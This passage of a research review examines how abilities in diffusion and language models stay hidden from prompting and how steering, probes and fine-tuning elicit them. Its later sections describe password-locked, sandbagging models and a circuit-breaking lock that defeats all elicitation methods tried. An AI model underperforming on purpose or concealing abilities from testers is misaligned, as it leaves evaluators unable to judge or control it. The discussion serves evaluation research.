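The way researchers score combinations can also make progress look more sudden. Okawa and colleagues scored pictures of small blue triangles, a class two changes away from the nearest training class, by multiplying the probabilities that shape, colour and size were right. This score rose sharply late in training. A score that added the three contributions rose much more smoothly, because it included partial credit for the concepts the model had already learned.

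They also give a small formula for this. If a model needs n separate skills and has the same chance p of picking up each missing one at every step, the chance that it has all of them by step t is

P = [1 − (1 − p)ᵗ]ⁿ

With p = 0.001, this chance reaches 80% after about 1,610 steps for one skill, 2,250 for two and 2,630 for three. The formula explains why combinations arrive late, but it can't show whether a single skill arrives gradually, because it assumes that each one switches on in a single step.

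Multiplying the accuracies also explains little about the small blue circle. In the runs with a weak colour signal, the model got the size right before the colour changed, so the joint accuracy mostly followed the colour accuracy. The question there is whether the model learned one concept, colour, suddenly.

### Grokking and progress that accuracy doesn't show

The late success of ordinary prompting looks much like grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new examples jumps long after it has learned to fit its training examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained 30% of the possible sums. The networks soon got all of those sums right, but failed on the rest until about 10,000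 passes through the data, when their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers worked out how a trained network does the sums. It turns each number into positions on a circle and adds the numbers by adding rotations, using five main frequencies. They then measured how the network performed over the course of training with only those frequencies kept, and with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed continuously before the jump, which came as weight decay, a pressure in training towards smaller weights, removed the memorized answers.

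So these networks also had an ability that ordinary testing missed, but they had built it up gradually. Park and colleagues give two reasons for treating their result as different. First, they test combinations outside the training distribution, whereas studies of grokking usually test held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Second, they find a sudden change even when they intervene on the model's internal representations.

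The first difference is real, but it has no bearing on how quickly the ability arrives. The second depends on what the researchers measured. They intervened inside the model but still scored the result by whether a picture passed as blue and small, and a pass/fail score can hide gradual progress. Nanda and colleagues found gradual progress only after analyzing the method their network used, and the circle study contains no comparable analysis of the U-Net.

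*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that researchers typically derive such progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A rough version for the circle model could easily be made by putting the finished embedding module into each earlier U-Net, as Park and colleagues did, and recording the circles' average blueness instead of how many pass. A slow rise in blueness before step 6,000 would count against a sudden transition.

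Researchers still disagree about whether grokking itself is a phase transition. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, argues that it is, based on patterns in the training gradients at eight model sizes. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) argues that researchers making this claim should vary the size of the system in a controlled way, measure something in the network's internal representations, rule out a smooth crossover, and check separately which type of transition it is.

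In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, which distinguishes it from a smooth crossover. Park and colleagues tried networks with 64 to 512 channels per layer but don't report whether the change became sharper in the wider ones, so we can't yet tell from the circle runs whether it is a phase transition.

### When abilities appear in other models

Bradley offers some evidence on timing from the models that had to draw more objects than in training. In models that receive a list or grid of requested locations, Bradley tracked locality by measuring what share of the requests' total influence at the requested locations comes from the matching request. The study compares this share with the number of extra objects at three points in training, after roughly 17, 34 and 134 million images. In several models the two rose together.

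This suggests that the internal structure and the visible ability can develop at the same time, without a long hidden phase. But three checkpoints, the last two 100 million images apart, are too few to tell how sharply either one changed. The share would be more useful if measured at many closely spaced checkpoints, since it can take any value between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on whether a picture passes a test.

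The best evidence for abrupt learning comes from language models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, models had to complete a repeated string of numbers. Runs learned this at different, apparently random times, and some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all the runs at the two largest sizes succeeded.

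Baherwani and colleagues also tracked the probability the model gave the correct next token, to check that the jump didn't come from all-or-nothing scoring. It stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. This is stronger evidence than a pass rate, but the underlying change could still be smooth. A language model computes probabilities from internal scores, and with two possible answers, a steady rise in the correct answer's score relative to the other's, from −5 to 5, takes its probability from 0.7% to 99.3%. The checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a quick but continuous rise could happen between two of them.

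They then looked for the cause in the models' attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on. They copied the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, and the earlier model could then do most or all of the task. This is much like swapping in the finished embedding module in the circle experiment, and it raises the same doubt about how much the intervention supplies. In a task where the model had to choose between two names, one of the copied heads had shifted its attention from the wrong name to the right one, so copying its pattern directed the earlier model's attention to the answer.

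The interventions on the circle models began to work at about the same step for every seed, but in Pythia the timing varied widely between seeds. Baherwani and colleagues tested ordinary prompts and copied patterns back by only one checkpoint, so they could have missed an earlier ability with more regular timing. Copying the patterns into much earlier checkpoints would show whether the rest of each network was ready at a similar step in every run.

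Even within the same task, individual models learned to complete some strings earlier than others, though they partly reused the same attention heads across strings. An average over many strings could therefore rise smoothly even if the model learned each one abruptly. These models are small and the tasks are simple, so more complex abilities may develop differently.

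## The gap in photographs and large text-to-image models

Hidden capabilities are harder to test for in photographs than in images of circles, because concepts such as "woman" or "hat" can't be set to exact values and the classifiers that detect them make mistakes. With large text-to-image models, it is also hard to know whether a combination of concepts is really unseen, because the training data contains billions of pictures.

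### Women with hats

Park and colleagues ran two experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled for attributes such as gender, smiling and hats. They used the same diffusion model as for the circles, but with 64-by-64-pixel photographs. The conditioning vector had four numbers, two to mark male or female and two to mark whether the second attribute was present. In each experiment, they trained the model on three of the four combinations for 2 million gradient steps, a hundred times as many as for the circles.

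In the hat experiment, the missing combination was women with hats. The ordinary prompt for it never worked, and the path through concept space ended near women without hats. With the latent intervention, accuracy on women with hats rose at around step 500,000, so for the last three quarters of training the intervention could produce this combination when the prompt could not.

This is the closest match in photographs to the circle result. The same check applies here, since the intervention failed on earlier copies of the model and so can't put hats on women by itself. The result probably comes from very few runs, though. Each CelebA run took about 24 hours on one processor, so the paper's total of about 100 processor-hours allows at most four such runs across both experiments.

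The other experiment held out smiling women. It used 30,000 pictures of each class, so training for 2 million steps in batches of 64 took about 1,400 passes through the training set. The prompt for a smiling woman first produced women who weren't smiling. Then the path turned, as it had for the circles, but the generated pictures stayed biased towards the training classes, and as the model improved on one concept, it got worse on the other.

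Park and colleagues write in the main text that the model learned to generalize, but in the appendix they write that it had not fully done so after 2 million steps. The appendix is safer to rely on because it gives the details. Park and colleagues report no intervention for smiling women, so the turn is the only sign of a hidden ability, and the small linear networks described earlier can turn without having a hidden ability.

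The classifier was 95% and 97% accurate on the two attributes in real photographs. If its errors are independent, it gets both right about 92% of the time. It may do worse on generated faces. This is accurate enough to distinguish a prompt that almost never works from one that usually does, but not to measure small improvements.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also studied gender and hats in CelebA, using 4,000 pictures of each of the four combinations and captions such as "a woman wearing a hat". They trained four models with different seeds for each dataset and scored 100 pictures per target combination. Two findings from the overlapping shapes also held for these photographs. Reachability fell steeply once hats appeared in less than about 1% of the pictures (roughly 160). The models got the full combination right about half the time when the captions omitted one attribute and about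 a quarter of the time when they omitted both, as expected from chance.

Another of their tests nearly repeats the hat experiment. The researchers started with a training set of only men with hats and women without hats, then gradually added men without hats, which gave the same three combinations that Park and colleagues had used. Reachability for women with hats rose, although they had added no pictures of women with hats, and steering consistently did better than prompting.

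That agrees with the hidden-capability reading, but the researchers fitted the steering vector on 100 pictures of women with hats and reported the better of two places to add it. Women with hats were also the hardest combination to generate in the balanced dataset, where they appeared in a quarter of the training pictures, so some of the difficulty would remain even if the training data included the combination.

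### Stable Diffusion

The evidence from Stable Diffusion is much more limited. Park and colleagues showed that overprompting could improve unfamiliar combinations in version 1.4, and they call this result a proof of concept. They report neither a sample size nor a success rate, so the result shows that the effect can occur in a large model but not how often it does.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested three prompts on version 1.5. For each, they fitted a steering vector to 200 pictures of the target, then compared 50 pictures made with and without it from the same starting noise. They show seven pairs per prompt and describe the results, but give no success rates.

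| Prompt | Training captions | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| A beaker | about 52,000 contain "beaker" | pictures without a beaker often gained one |
| A person walking left | 431 contain "walking left", over 3.45 million contain "walking" | often little change, and some people turned right |
| A rainbow in black and white | no count given | some grey arcs, some faded or missing rainbows, some wood-grain patterns, some still coloured |

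The people who turned right are the most informative failure, because all 200 target pictures showed someone walking left. This fits the finding from the synthetic shapes that steering works poorly for a concept the captions don't name.

None of the three prompts clearly describes a combination missing from the training pictures. The counts come from captions in LAION, the main source of Stable Diffusion's training pictures, and a caption can leave out what its picture shows. Many of the people in the 3.45 million "walking" pictures must be walking left. LAION probably also contains black-and-white photographs of rainbows with captions that mention only the rainbow. When steering succeeds in Stable Diffusion, it may therefore bring back something the model has seen many times. In the CelebA experiments, by contrast, the researchers chose the training pictures and left the target out, apart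 from any mislabelled faces.

The sources of the target pictures raise a related doubt. Some pictures came from photograph collections, and others from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, another image generator. Prompts could presumably already produce any that Stable Diffusion had made, while the rest could have added information that the model lacked.

### Are the missing combinations in the model at all?

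Two papers seem to disagree about whether diffusion models can generate unseen combinations. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, recover such combinations from what a trained model has learned about which images are probable. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, argue that standard diffusion models often can't produce them, whatever one does at generation time.

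Both methods use the model's score, the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable. In the notation used earlier, the score is −ε̂/σ, where ε̂ is the noise prediction.

The method of Wang and colleagues starts from one example picture of the unseen combination and adds noise to it. It then follows the score uphill, with no description, until it reaches a local peak of probability:

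z ← z + η · score(z)

Here η is the step size. At a peak the score is zero, so the predicted noise is zero too, and z/α is a clean picture. Repeating the climb from several noise levels gives a set of such pictures, called prototypes. The method picks the ones that together best match the example and blends them pixel by pixel. If prototype j has value mⱼ at some pixel, variance sⱼ² and weight wⱼ, the blended value is

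m = Σ(wⱼmⱼ/sⱼ²) / Σ(wⱼ/sⱼ²)

The weight is high where that prototype matches the example. The blend and its variance then replace the conditional noise prediction in classifier-free guidance, and the model samples new pictures around the blend. In an optional last step, the researchers fine-tune the model on 256 of these pictures to teach it a new label for the combination.

The researchers tested this on coloured handwritten digits (ColorMNIST), training on 120 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour and holding out 40. On CelebA, they trained on 51 combinations of facial attributes and held out 23. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if the generated pictures both look like real examples of the combination and cover their variety. They computed it against pictures other than the starting examples.

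| Method | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest training class | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Random variation around the example picture | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Blended prototypes | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Blended prototypes, then fine-tuning | 76.3% | 24.7% |

The digit result is strong, but for faces, the blend scored below simple variation around the example and did better only after fine-tuning. About 75% of the blended faces fell within the range of real ones, but they covered only 9% of the variety of real faces.

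The example picture also supplies far more information than a label would, since a 32-by-32 colour picture takes up to 24,576 bits and naming one of 160 combinations takes just over seven. On the digits, random variation scored zero, which shows that the picture alone wasn't enough and the model contributed something. But the peaks came from a search that started at the answer, so they show that the model treats the unseen combination as a plausible image, not that it could have found it unaided. These models also had one label for each whole combination, so a held-out combination had no ordinary prompt that could fail.

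Soiffer and colleagues don't start from an example. They try to build the target from separate conditions, using the formula

P_target(x) ∝ P₁(x) · P₂(x) / P₀(x)

For instance, P₁ could describe rooms with a couch, P₂ rooms with a painting and P₀ rooms in general. The score of the target is then the score of P₁ plus that of P₂ minus that of P₀. This can go wrong because combining the scores of the noised distributions doesn't give exactly the score of the noised target, and because the learned scores are inaccurate where the model had little training data.

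To separate the two errors, they used two-dimensional Gaussian distributions, whose exact scores they could calculate. In one test, P₀ had a variance of 1 in both directions. P₁ had a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and P₂ the reverse. The target then has a variance of 10 in both directions, so a typical point lies about three units from the center both horizontally and vertically, where none of the three sources has much data.

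With exact scores, the generated samples were 0.11 from the target on the paper's distance measure. With scores learned from 10,000 samples, the distance was 0.39. A correction designed to fix the first kind of error, run with 256 parallel samples, did not change the distance for exact scores but increased it to 2.82 for learned ones. When the target lay inside the region covered by the sources, the learned scores produced samples close to it with or without the correction (0.07 and 0.08). This is good evidence that poor scores caused the failure, rather than the way they were combined.

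Their test with pictures of rooms is less convincing. In the version meant to put the target outside the training data, couches and coffee tables never appeared together in the output, and many objects looked warped. Each source was 95% one kind of room and about 1.7% each of the other three, including rooms with both objects. With these proportions, the formula gives a relative weight of 0.95 × 0.017/0.017 = 0.95 to rooms with only a couch, the same to rooms with only a table, and 0.017 × 0.017/0.017 = 0.017 to rooms with both. Even a perfect sampler would then put both objects in only about 1% of its pictures, so the missing combination isn't a sign of trouble, though the warping still is.

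The two papers are compatible. The digit models were trained on three quarters of the possible combinations and had an example of the missing one, while the Gaussian models worked in a region with almost no data and had no example. Soiffer and colleagues also limit their conjecture to certain settings and to standard models composed at generation time.

The circle experiment used a standard model, and its result counts against the broader reading that such models can't draw anything outside their training data. Its latent intervention uses one altered description instead of adding scores from several, so it relies on whatever the shared network has learned about combining colour and size. Sharing a network seems to help in the newer study too, where composing separate models, each trained on one condition, gave larger score errors than a single conditional model.

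### How far to trust exaggerated conditions

How reliably overprompting works depends on how the model extrapolates. Sethi and colleagues measure extrapolation directly in the Visual Generative Lab, a set of controlled experiments, but mostly for single values rather than new combinations.

Accuracy on circle size fell from 100% to 51.5% outside the training range of 5 to 20 pixels, and the limit was quite sharp. All three training runs succeeded at 24 pixels and failed from 27, and at the small end they succeeded at 3 and failed at 1. Classifier-free guidance hardly helped. In a model trained for it, guidance scales of up to 4 moved the upper limit from 22 to 24 pixels, and scales of 10 or more reduced accuracy outside the training range to below 10%.

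The overprompting in the circle experiment went much further in relative terms, overshooting the ordinary blue by nearly twice the gap between red and blue. It could still work because the circle classifier was lenient about shades, whereas the size test allowed a radius error of only about 5%.

At every radius outside the training range except 1 pixel, the circles matched the request better than circles of the nearest training size would have, even when the model failed to produce the requested size. An exaggerated condition can therefore push a picture in the right direction even when it is far beyond the values the model follows exactly, and overprompting needs only the right direction.

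Performance on rotation can depend heavily on the random seed. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds on arrows at angles from 45° to 315° and tested them on the missing angles. Four had an average error below 2°, three were off by 8° to 15°, and three by more than 30°. An evaluator who tried an exaggerated condition on just one of these models could misjudge what the method can do. The type of network also matters. A U-Net, the type used for the coloured circles, scored only 21.2% on sizes outside the range, and on rotation it did no better than always drawing the nearest training angle.

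Exaggerating one concept can also damage another. In models that controlled both position and size, a position outside the training range cut size accuracy from nearly 100% to 8.9%, even though the requested sizes were within range. Sizes outside the range left position, shape and colour intact. The study treats colours as fixed categories, so it doesn't directly test an exaggerated blue. The exaggeration itself may spoil an image, so a failed overprompt is weak evidence that an ability is missing. Trying several milder strengths is a better test than using one extreme value.

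Exaggerated numbers in captions are of little use with existing text-to-image models. Sethi and colleagues prompted eight pretrained models. None followed a requested size, and the best produced the requested number of objects 58% of the time.

### Directions inside SDXL and FLUX

Steering is another way to push a large model, but someone has to choose a direction. In *ELROND* (2026), Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues found directions without choosing a target first. They worked mainly with SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, and a faster version trained to imitate it. They generated 10,000 pictures from a single prompt, such as "A picture of a cat", and paired them. For each pair, they calculated how the embedding of "cat" would have to change to move the model's prediction from one picture towards the other. They extracted the main directions from 10,000 of these changes.

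The study includes the random-direction control that the circle experiment lacks. Moving the embedding along the discovered directions changed the pictures about three times as much as moving it equally far in random directions. For cats, the average perceptual distance was 0.230 for discovered directions and 0.068 for random ones. At least in SDXL, then, most changes to the embedding have little effect on the picture, and only specific directions change what it shows.

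Steering also restored variety that the faster model seemed to have lost. Skierś and colleagues used a standard measure of distance between sets of images to compare its pictures with those of the original SDXL. Random mixtures of three discovered directions halved the distance for dogs, from 50.3 to 25.1, but barely changed it for monsters, from 104.0 to 99.6. So the faster model could draw a wider range of dogs than the plain prompt produced. But steering was compared only with that prompt and another steering method. A more detailed prompt, naming a breed or a pose, might have produced many of the same pictures. None of these tests involved combinations known to be absent from training.

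Most of these methods add a fixed direction, so they move the model's internal vectors in a straight line. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Butt, Skierś and colleagues tested whether a straight line is enough in FLUX.1, a newer text-to-image model. They prompted it for five ordered stages of a concept, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and recorded the internal vectors for each. The vectors for the middle stages did not lie on the line between those for the first and last. When the researchers steered along that line, the pictures tended to stay at the first stage and then jump to the last.

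They then fitted a curve through all five stages and steered along it, changing direction as they went. In the fastest version of FLUX.1, this reduced the distance to the reference pictures from 47.9 to 28.6. The curve also extended more accurately to later stages they had left out of the fit. Ordinary prompts produced all the stages, so these results are about how to steer between them and aren't evidence of abilities that prompts miss.

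Straight-line interventions did reach both ends, which is enough when the question is only whether a circle is red or blue. For a concept with several stages, a straight-line intervention may fail because it follows the wrong path, even if the model has the ability.

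## The gap in language models and what it means for testing them

In the circle experiment, interventions produced the right picture before ordinary prompts did. At least one language model has shown the opposite order. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of CrystalCoder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, saved during training. Prompts could make the model express anger at an earlier stage than steering could. Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the effect rose sharply.

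### Prompts that worked before steering did

She and colleagues looked for a steering direction for each of six emotions. For anger, they paired scenarios such as someone jumping a queue with scenarios for other emotions, such as finding an old photograph of a person one has lost. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence about the intensity of the emotion. The researchers recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of each text, h⁺ for anger and h⁻ for the other emotion, and subtracted one from the other. From 256 such differences they extracted the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. They then added this direction v to the top ten of the model's 32 layers during generation:

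h′ = h + c · v

They give the strength c as 40 in their description of the method, but in their list of limitations they put the best value for this family of models at about 10. ChatGPT rated how strongly each reply expressed the emotion, on a scale that set the finished chat model's steered reply at 10.

Steering worked earliest for anger and fear. For sadness, surprise and disgust, it had an effect only at later checkpoints. The effect was weaker, and the results were still inconclusive at the end of training. Steering towards correct answers on four sets of reading and science questions lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. For two of the sets, it helped only at the final checkpoint.

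This doesn't show that steering has to come second. At early checkpoints, the first principal component accounted for about as much of the variation as the next few, so the method had no clear direction to pick. Either the model had no usable anger direction yet, or it had one that this method couldn't find. An optimized steering vector, like those in the experiment with overlapping shapes, might have worked sooner.

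Using one strength and one set of layers for every emotion may also have affected the order, because an emotion that needs a stronger intervention will seem to appear later. In the finished chat model, adding "happiness" at strength 40 to the last seven layers barely changed a reply, while adding it to the last eleven made the reply gush. For anger, seven layers were enough to produce a stream of abuse.

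The researchers also had to fine-tune each checkpoint on conversations before testing it, because the raw checkpoints could not hold one; for example, one answered an insult by announcing a band's new album. They describe the fine-tuning data as a tenth of a 458-million-token collection, but their listed settings come to only about half a million tokens. With either amount, some of the early checkpoints' ability to sound angry on request may come from this fine-tuning.

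The prompts in the two studies also differ in difficulty. Angry people are common in ordinary text, so a language model is trained on many examples that connect the word "anger" to angry sentences. The circle model was never trained on a description of a small blue circle. Prompting may start to work before latent interventions do for familiar requests and after them for unseen combinations, but nobody has tested both kinds of request on the same model.

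### Answers that a probe finds first

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's hidden states without changing what the model does, gives a different order again. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, and trained probes at checkpoints during training to predict each token of the correct answer. On all eight tasks and at all five model sizes probed, the probe could identify the correct token before the model reached 50% accuracy.

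However, the model's score counts only answers that are entirely correct, while the probe's counts each correct token. If the probe's errors are independent, its accuracy per token can be converted into the share of whole answers it would get right. The table gives this share for the smallest model at medium difficulty, at the last checkpoint before it learned each task.

| Task | Model, whole answers | Probe, single tokens | Probe, whole answers (estimated) |
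|---|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0% | 81% | 35% |
| Reversing five digits | 2% | 83% | 39% |
| Sorting five digits | 34% | 98% | 90% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 43% | 75% | 42–56% |
| Multiplying one digit by two | 44% | 76% | 44–58% |

(The ranges cover answers of three and two digits.) The probe keeps a large lead on copying, reversing and sorting, but loses most or all of it on addition and multiplication. These two are among the tasks the models take longest to learn, and a hidden ability would matter most on such tasks.

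The table also can't show how long the probe was ahead of the model. The smallest model learned to copy five digits at training step 700, and Billa saved checkpoints every 100 steps at that stage, so the 0% and 81% were measured just before the model succeeded.

Billa also proposes a warning sign that takes less work to measure, the effective number of dimensions that a model's hidden states occupy. This number falls early in training and then recovers, and for every hard task it reached its low point before the model learned the task. But the low point came within roughly the first thousand steps on all tasks, so it would precede anything the model learned later. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, it came at step 32 for a logical deduction task on which the model reached 50% accuracy only at step 143,000, so an evaluator couldn't have used it to predict when that would happen.

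### Why readable information isn't yet an ability

A probe can find the right answer even when the model has not learned the task. In copying, for example, the digits to copy are in the prompt, so the hidden states may well contain them even if the model has not learned to copy, and a probe trained on the right answers can learn to extract them. In the comparison task, where the only answers are "less", "equal" and "greater", probes did well even on networks with random weights.

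A probe on the last layer also does much the same job as the model's output weights. A language model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix of weights to score every possible next token. The probe multiplies the same hidden state by new weights, which the researcher has trained on correct answers. Its success therefore shows that the model could give those answers if someone replaced its output weights. This is useful to know, and it resembles the experiment in which Park and colleagues put a finished embedding network into an early circle model. But the new weights help produce the answers. The smallest model has 128 numbers in its hidden state, so a probe that chooses among ten digits has about 1,300 trainable weights.

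Another problem with probing earlier layers is that later layers may never use what the probe reads. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, puts this as "accessibility is not use". Lam-Muir trained a 30-million-parameter network to follow chains of relations, such as finding the entity three links from a starting point, and probed its hidden states on questions it had not yet answered correctly.

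When the questions were English-like sentences, the probe picked the right answer out of 40 possibilities 5.6% of the time. The same probe on an untrained network scored 2.5%, but favouring common answers would have scored 4.8%. The result was clearer for a second network, trained on abstract symbols, where the probe scored 10.2%, against 4.6% for both the untrained network and favouring common answers. Some information about the answer was present before the network could give it, but far too little to count as a hidden ability to answer the questions.

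The English-like network also took 13,055 passes through its training data to master chains of three links, and then mastered chains of four in eight more passes. During the first 13,055, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-link questions right. Lam-Muir does not conclude that the four-link ability was already there and only needed eliciting, because the network may instead have learned a component that made the next skill quick to acquire.

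The design did not allow tracking the probe's accuracy over the whole stretch, because only questions the network still got wrong qualified for probing. The easier ones dropped out as the network learned them, so a rise or fall in accuracy might have reflected the changing questions rather than a change in the network. Tracking any hidden ability only on prompts that still fail has the same problem.

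An intervention that produces the right output is therefore stronger evidence than a probe, because it shows that the rest of the network can turn the altered signal into an answer or a picture, which a probe doesn't test.

### Models trained to hide an ability

With ordinary models, evaluators rarely know whether an ability is missing or hidden. The password-locked models mentioned earlier avoid this problem because researchers deliberately hid the ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in *The Elicitation Game*, prompting and fine-tuning recovered the hidden performance without the password, but steering did not. It also reports that only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks.

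Le and colleagues partly reverse the earlier conclusion about steering. The earlier study added a direction to the model's hidden states. Le and colleagues instead set the signal along that direction, at a few selected layers, to its value when the model performs honestly. On multiple-choice questions, this matched fine-tuning, which recovered 90% to 103% of the lost performance on the same eleven models. In the table, 0% is the locked model's score and 100% is its score with the password.

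| Model and task | Lost performance recovered by the new steering |
|---|---|
| Eleven locked models, multiple choice | 94–101% |
| Two Mistral models from The Elicitation Game, multiple choice | 94% and 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B from The Elicitation Game, multiple choice | 44% |
| Three models specialized in code, programming | 92–105% |
| One general model, programming | 39% |
| Model with a second defence added to the lock | −11% |

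The programming results are weaker evidence of a reversal than the multiple-choice results. Le and colleagues trained their own locked programming models, which may be easier to unlock than those in the earlier study. The general model also lost much of its programming skill when they steered it.

The reason adding a direction had failed matters to anyone who relies on steering. When the researchers gradually moved the signal in a small Qwen model from its locked value to its honest one, accuracy stayed low until the signal was about 60% of the way there, then jumped. An evaluator whose push stopped short of that threshold would see no effect, and could easily conclude that steering doesn't work or that the model has no hidden capability.

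The method needs examples of the model performing honestly to show which value to aim for. Two to five pairs of honest and locked responses were enough, and they could come from a different subject. Examples from school science questions recovered about 90% of the lost performance on hazardous-knowledge questions. But the examples had to come from a model that hid its ability in the same way. A direction found in a model prompted to answer badly recovered almost nothing in a model trained to answer badly. A version of the method that used no password recovered only about 28%. An evaluator who suspects an unknown lock may have no suitable examples.

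The locked models were deliberately trained to fail, whereas the circle model's prompt fails because training never connected the description to the ability. Training a model to fail may leave an unusually simple switch for the ability inside the network. It is still unknown whether steering would work as well on abilities that are hidden by accident.

### Steering and information that don't reach the words

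Two more studies look at ordinary, unlocked models that seem to hold information they don't express. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models to classify user requests by three yes-or-no properties: whether answering needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as booking a flight does. Probes on the models' hidden states got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 test requests. When asked to state the properties after four examples, the same models scored 54% to 69%.

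Some of this gap comes from differences between the two tests. Each probe was trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained a written explanation and four examples. The labels also follow particular conventions. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. A simple classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 83% after the same training, well above the accuracy of the models' stated answers. Much of the probes' lead may therefore come from learning the labelling rules.

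The probes did clearly outperform the text-only classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording, scoring 58% to 62% compared with 36% to 39%. So the hidden states carry information beyond the surface wording. Choo and colleagues caution that their results don't show the models could never state the labels, since a better prompt or some training might make that possible.

In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) found a case where steering changes a model's hidden state but has little effect on the words it writes. They compared models that write out their reasoning with models that do part of it in "continuous thoughts", hidden states that go back into the network as input without first becoming text. They steered both kinds on sentiment, political stance and truthfulness.

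In versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the push moved the hidden states slightly further in the model with continuous thoughts than in the model that wrote its reasoning out, but it changed the probability of the target words only 1% to 5% as much. The share of replies that took on the target sentiment was 3% with continuous thoughts and 46% with written reasoning. The gap varied more in versions of the older Llama-2-7B, where the change in word probabilities was 5% to 57% as large. A classifier could still read the relevant information from the continuous thoughts in both sets of models.

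The models in each comparison don't have identical weights, so the difference may not come entirely from the form of reasoning. Still, the result matters for evaluators because it isn't enough to check that an intervention has moved the hidden state. If the output stays the same, the model may lack the ability, or the effect of the intervention may have faded before the model began to write.

### What a failed test shows

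Repeated failures with a prompt show that the model rarely succeeds with it, and the number of attempts determines how low a success rate testers can infer. If a model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate with the prompt is probably below 3%. But a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, so a user who keeps trying and can recognize a correct answer might still get one.

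The test shows much less about how the model would respond to other prompts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic work on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a test configuration unless it describes how the researchers elicited the capability. The circle runs in which the model never responded to the ordinary prompt are a simple example.

Evaluators need several methods because each one misses different things. Prompting failed to produce small blue circles, though a stronger intervention succeeded. Steering did not elicit anger from a model that expressed it when prompted. In The Elicitation Game, fine-tuning revealed programming skill that both prompting and steering had missed. If three methods each missed a hidden ability 30% of the time, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time.

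But failures are not always independent, as the last row of the table of locked models shows. Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts a locked model's internal signals whenever the password is missing. The new steering and the other methods they tried all failed on this model, including fine-tuning, which recovered at most 19% of the lost performance. With the password, the model still scored within four percentage points of the original. An evaluator without the password could have tried all of these methods and wrongly concluded that the ability was gone.

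So even a thorough set of failed tests can't give an upper bound on what a model can do. Le and colleagues cite Che and colleagues, who disagree and argue that tampering with weights or hidden states gives upper-bound estimates, while ordinary prompts give only lower bounds. Tampering often finds more than prompting, and it may go beyond anything most users would try. But the circuit-broken model shows that tampering can still reveal far less than the model can do.

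Tests can also overestimate a model's hidden capabilities. Fine-tuning may teach a skill instead of eliciting it, though measurements like those of Donoway and colleagues can help distinguish the two. The scoring can also make a method look more effective than it is. On a circuit-broken model from The Elicitation Game, steering seemed to recover 89% of the lost performance when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35%. A high score after elicitation therefore shows what the model and the method can do together under that way of scoring.

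### What testers and safety frameworks ask for

Government testers have begun to write these lessons down. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out shared practice for the network's ten members, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It defines capability elicitation as experiments that unlock or enhance a model's abilities after training, and says they need only aim for a level relevant to what the test is meant to measure, not the upper limit. It also warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

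This definition covers both "unlocking" and "enhancing", so it doesn't separate eliciting an ability from adding one. That may be reasonable for a safety test, where the danger is the same either way. The distinction matters more when the result is supposed to describe the model itself.

The Network's most concrete advice on tuning is to divide the test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for early exploration, about 70–80% for trying out prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. It also advises evaluators to record every setting they tried and why they dropped it. These rules would prevent the inflated scores that come from reporting the best of several settings on the same data, as in the circle study. But they also leave fewer questions for the final score. With 100 questions, the final set might contain only 25, and a score near 50% would then have a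 standard error of ten percentage points. The document therefore treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions matters more.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, focuses more on not underestimating a model. It lists better prompts, tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticize one another's work. Under the protocol, researchers also establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report negative results. None of the listed techniques changes a model's weights or hidden states, so they could all miss an ability that only fine-tuning or steering can reach.

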